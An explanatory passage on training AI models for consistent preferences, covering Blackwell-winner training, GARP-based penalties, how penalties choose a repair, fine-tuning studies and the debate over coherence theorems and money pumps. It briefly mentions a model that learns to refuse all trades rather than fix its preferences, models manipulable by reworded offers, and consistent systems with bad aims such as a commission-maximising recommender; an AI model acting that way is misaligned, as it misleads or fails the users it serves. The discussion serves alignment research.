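P_k(π over π′) + β × (distance of π′ from the reference model)

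The winner is the policy whose smallest value is highest. The number β sets the size of the penalty, which also simplifies training because a formula gives the opponent's best rival, so developers don't have to train a second model. For each prompt, training focuses on the criterion on which the model currently does worst.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues applied the method to a language model with 7 billion parameters. Its score on Arena-Hard, a test of general chat, rose from 42.4 to 49.2. A method that combined the criteria into one weighted score reached 42.5, and their method with a single overall verdict reached 44.2. On AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, the model scored almost the same with separate criteria (55.4) as with the overall verdict (55.3).

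A Blackwell winner protects against any criterion a user might apply, which makes sense when developers don't know what users care about. It doesn't help anyone decide which preference to give up. If the flat-hunter decided that her commute mattered most, she would want the garden flat every time, not one time in three.

### Penalising inconsistent choices

Better handling of cyclic feedback doesn't guarantee that the trained model chooses consistently. One test of consistency, GARP, checks whether some utility function could explain an agent's purchases. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that nobody has yet applied it to models trained with methods that relax the Bradley–Terry assumption.

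Andrews proposes training models directly for consistency. Developers would give the model artificial choice problems and penalise it when its answers violate GARP or similar conditions. Nobody would have to label the correct answers. The model would keep one role within each batch of problems, since a grocery shopper and a retirement planner need not have the same preferences. But it would still be penalised for any violations that arose because it answered differently when the same problem was reworded.

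The proposal relies on "if and only if" theorems, like the one that links GARP to utility functions. If the model has no violations, at least one utility function fits its choices, and no further test of the same choices can show them to be irrational in this sense, though new choices could. Andrews also describes a penalty for choices under uncertainty, which is zero exactly when one set of probabilities and one utility function (with diminishing returns to money) could together explain the choices.

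The theorems don't determine which utility function the model ends up with. Many functions usually fit the same choices, and the penalty is zero for all of them. A model that always spends its whole budget on the same good satisfies GARP, and one that always picks the option whose name comes first in the alphabet has no cycles. Andrews therefore treats the penalties as a supplement to other training signals.

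### How a penalty picks a repair

A penalty for inconsistency doesn't favour a repair on its merits, but training will still produce one. Take the invented system again, and suppose that developers penalise the square of the sum of its log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A. This sum is zero for any set of Bradley–Terry scores. The penalty pushes all three log-odds down with equal force, and how far each one moves depends on how easily the network can change it:

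| | Before training | All three equally easy to change | A over B twenty times easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 75% | 32% |
| B over C | 70% | 44% | 67% |
| C over A | 55% | 29% | 51% |
| Order | None | A, C, B | B, C, A |

Unless something else guides training, penalizing a system for inconsistency produces whichever repair is easiest to learn. If all three preferences in the cycle are equally easy to change, the result is the least-squares repair. If the answers about A and B are much easier to change, the system reverses its preference between them, even though it acted on that preference most consistently and nobody decided that it was the worst of the three.

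Developers can guide the repair if they know more about the preferences. For example, if they find that the system picks A over B only because A has a familiar name, they can also train it to keep its other two preferences, so that the penalty mainly changes the preference for A over B.

### Evidence from fine-tuning

Andrews cites several studies in which training made models' beliefs more coherent, but doesn't train a model to test the penalties. Kim and colleagues (2026) reduced one kind of inconsistency in language models' predictions by fine-tuning the models with a penalty for it. Chandak and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for forecasting events correctly, and their forecasts also became more consistent with each other, although the training didn't target consistency. Events can guide how inconsistent forecasts are corrected, but there is no equivalent for a preference between two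 flats.

*GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) puts consistency into the training data instead of using a penalty. The researchers generated 50,000 artificial shoppers by drawing purchases at random and rejecting any that would violate GARP. They used most of these shoppers to fine-tune Chronos-2, Amazon's forecasting model. They then tested the model on the choices of 154 people in an experiment with three goods. Only 20 of them satisfied GARP over all 50 of their choices. Even so, fine-tuning reduced the prediction error by 31% for the next choice and by 17–18% over the next five to fifteen. In the ten-choice test, the predictions became worse for 33 people.

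This shows that consistent data can help a model predict inconsistent people. It is weaker evidence about removing cycles, because the model predicts other people's choices rather than making its own. Aguiar and Kashaev also didn't fine-tune a comparison model on inconsistent shoppers, so some of the improvement may come from learning how prices and budgets limit what people buy.

They see their approach as compatible with Andrews's but worry that a penalty may affect training in unexpected ways and that someone has to choose its strength. The cost-efficiency index, which one of Andrews's penalties uses, also depends heavily on how researchers design the measurement. Artificial data avoid some of these problems and don't favour a single objective, because the shoppers have many different tastes. The model infers each shopper's tastes from their first 35 choices.

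### Will exploitation make agents consistent?

Some writers on AI safety expect capable agents to become consistent even if nobody trains them for it, because inconsistent agents lose resources. They often appeal to "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that an agent risks pursuing a dominated strategy unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some way that the agent cares about and no worse in any other.

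Critics object that no such theorem exists. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that preferences can be represented as maximizing expected utility exactly when they are complete, transitive and satisfy two other axioms, but it isn't about losses. Dutch book theorems are, but they restrict only beliefs. The complete class theorem does connect dominated strategies with expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments aren't theorems either, because they depend on debatable assumptions about how agents choose.

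The critics mainly doubt that exploitation would make preferences complete. An agent with preferential gaps can follow the rule of refusing anything it ranks below an option it has already turned down. If its strict preferences are transitive, it knows all the offers and it looks ahead, this rule never makes it act against a preference. Suppose the agent has turned down A, prefers A to B, and must now choose between B and C. The rule forbids B, which is a problem only if the agent prefers B to C. But then, by transitivity, it also prefers A to C, so it would have seen that both remaining options were worse than A and would not have turned A down. This argument doesn't apply to an agent with cyclic preferences, because its strict preferences aren't transitive.

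Defenders reply that a more limited theorem does cover cycles. If an agent has a fixed price for every swap and never loses overall on a series of swaps that ends where it began, it cannot be willing to pay for each swap in a cycle, because those payments would add up to a loss. Critics accept this, but point out that the theorem rules out only cycles, and that an agent with a price for every swap already has no gaps in its preferences. Another reply is that an agent with gaps may appear to an observer to have complete preferences if it sticks to its past choices.

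The two sides therefore disagree more about gaps than about cycles. Whether real agents will lose their cycles is a separate question. An AI Impacts essay argues, against the researcher Rohin Shah, that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour, but the strength of any such force depends on the offers agents actually receive. A merely possible loss may show that preferences are irrational, as *Money-Pump Arguments* holds. To predict that those preferences will change, we also need reason to think that someone will make the offers and that the losses can change the agent.

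A language model's weights don't change when it makes a bad trade in a conversation, so its developers would have to notice the loss and train the model to avoid such trades. Experiments on preference reversal suggest that the offers matter, since the reversals faded under money pumps but not in Loomes and colleagues' markets.

Whether a model can be exploited also depends on who makes the offers. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker suggests that a system you can't pump resources out of is acting like an agent. The other would add the qualification "with respect to you". A model might be safe from ordinary customers but not from a trader who knows which wordings change its choices.

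Even if exploitation removes a cycle, the repair may not be a good one, because reversing any of the three preferences stops the money pump. The agent could also learn to refuse all trades and keep its cyclic preferences.

A consistent system can also have bad aims. Andrews notes that the larger models in Mazeika and colleagues' study sometimes had unappealing goals. A flat-finding service that always recommends the flat with the highest commission has no cycle, and no trader could money-pump it. Its customers might still be better off with a service whose recommendations are cyclic but depend on size, view and commute.
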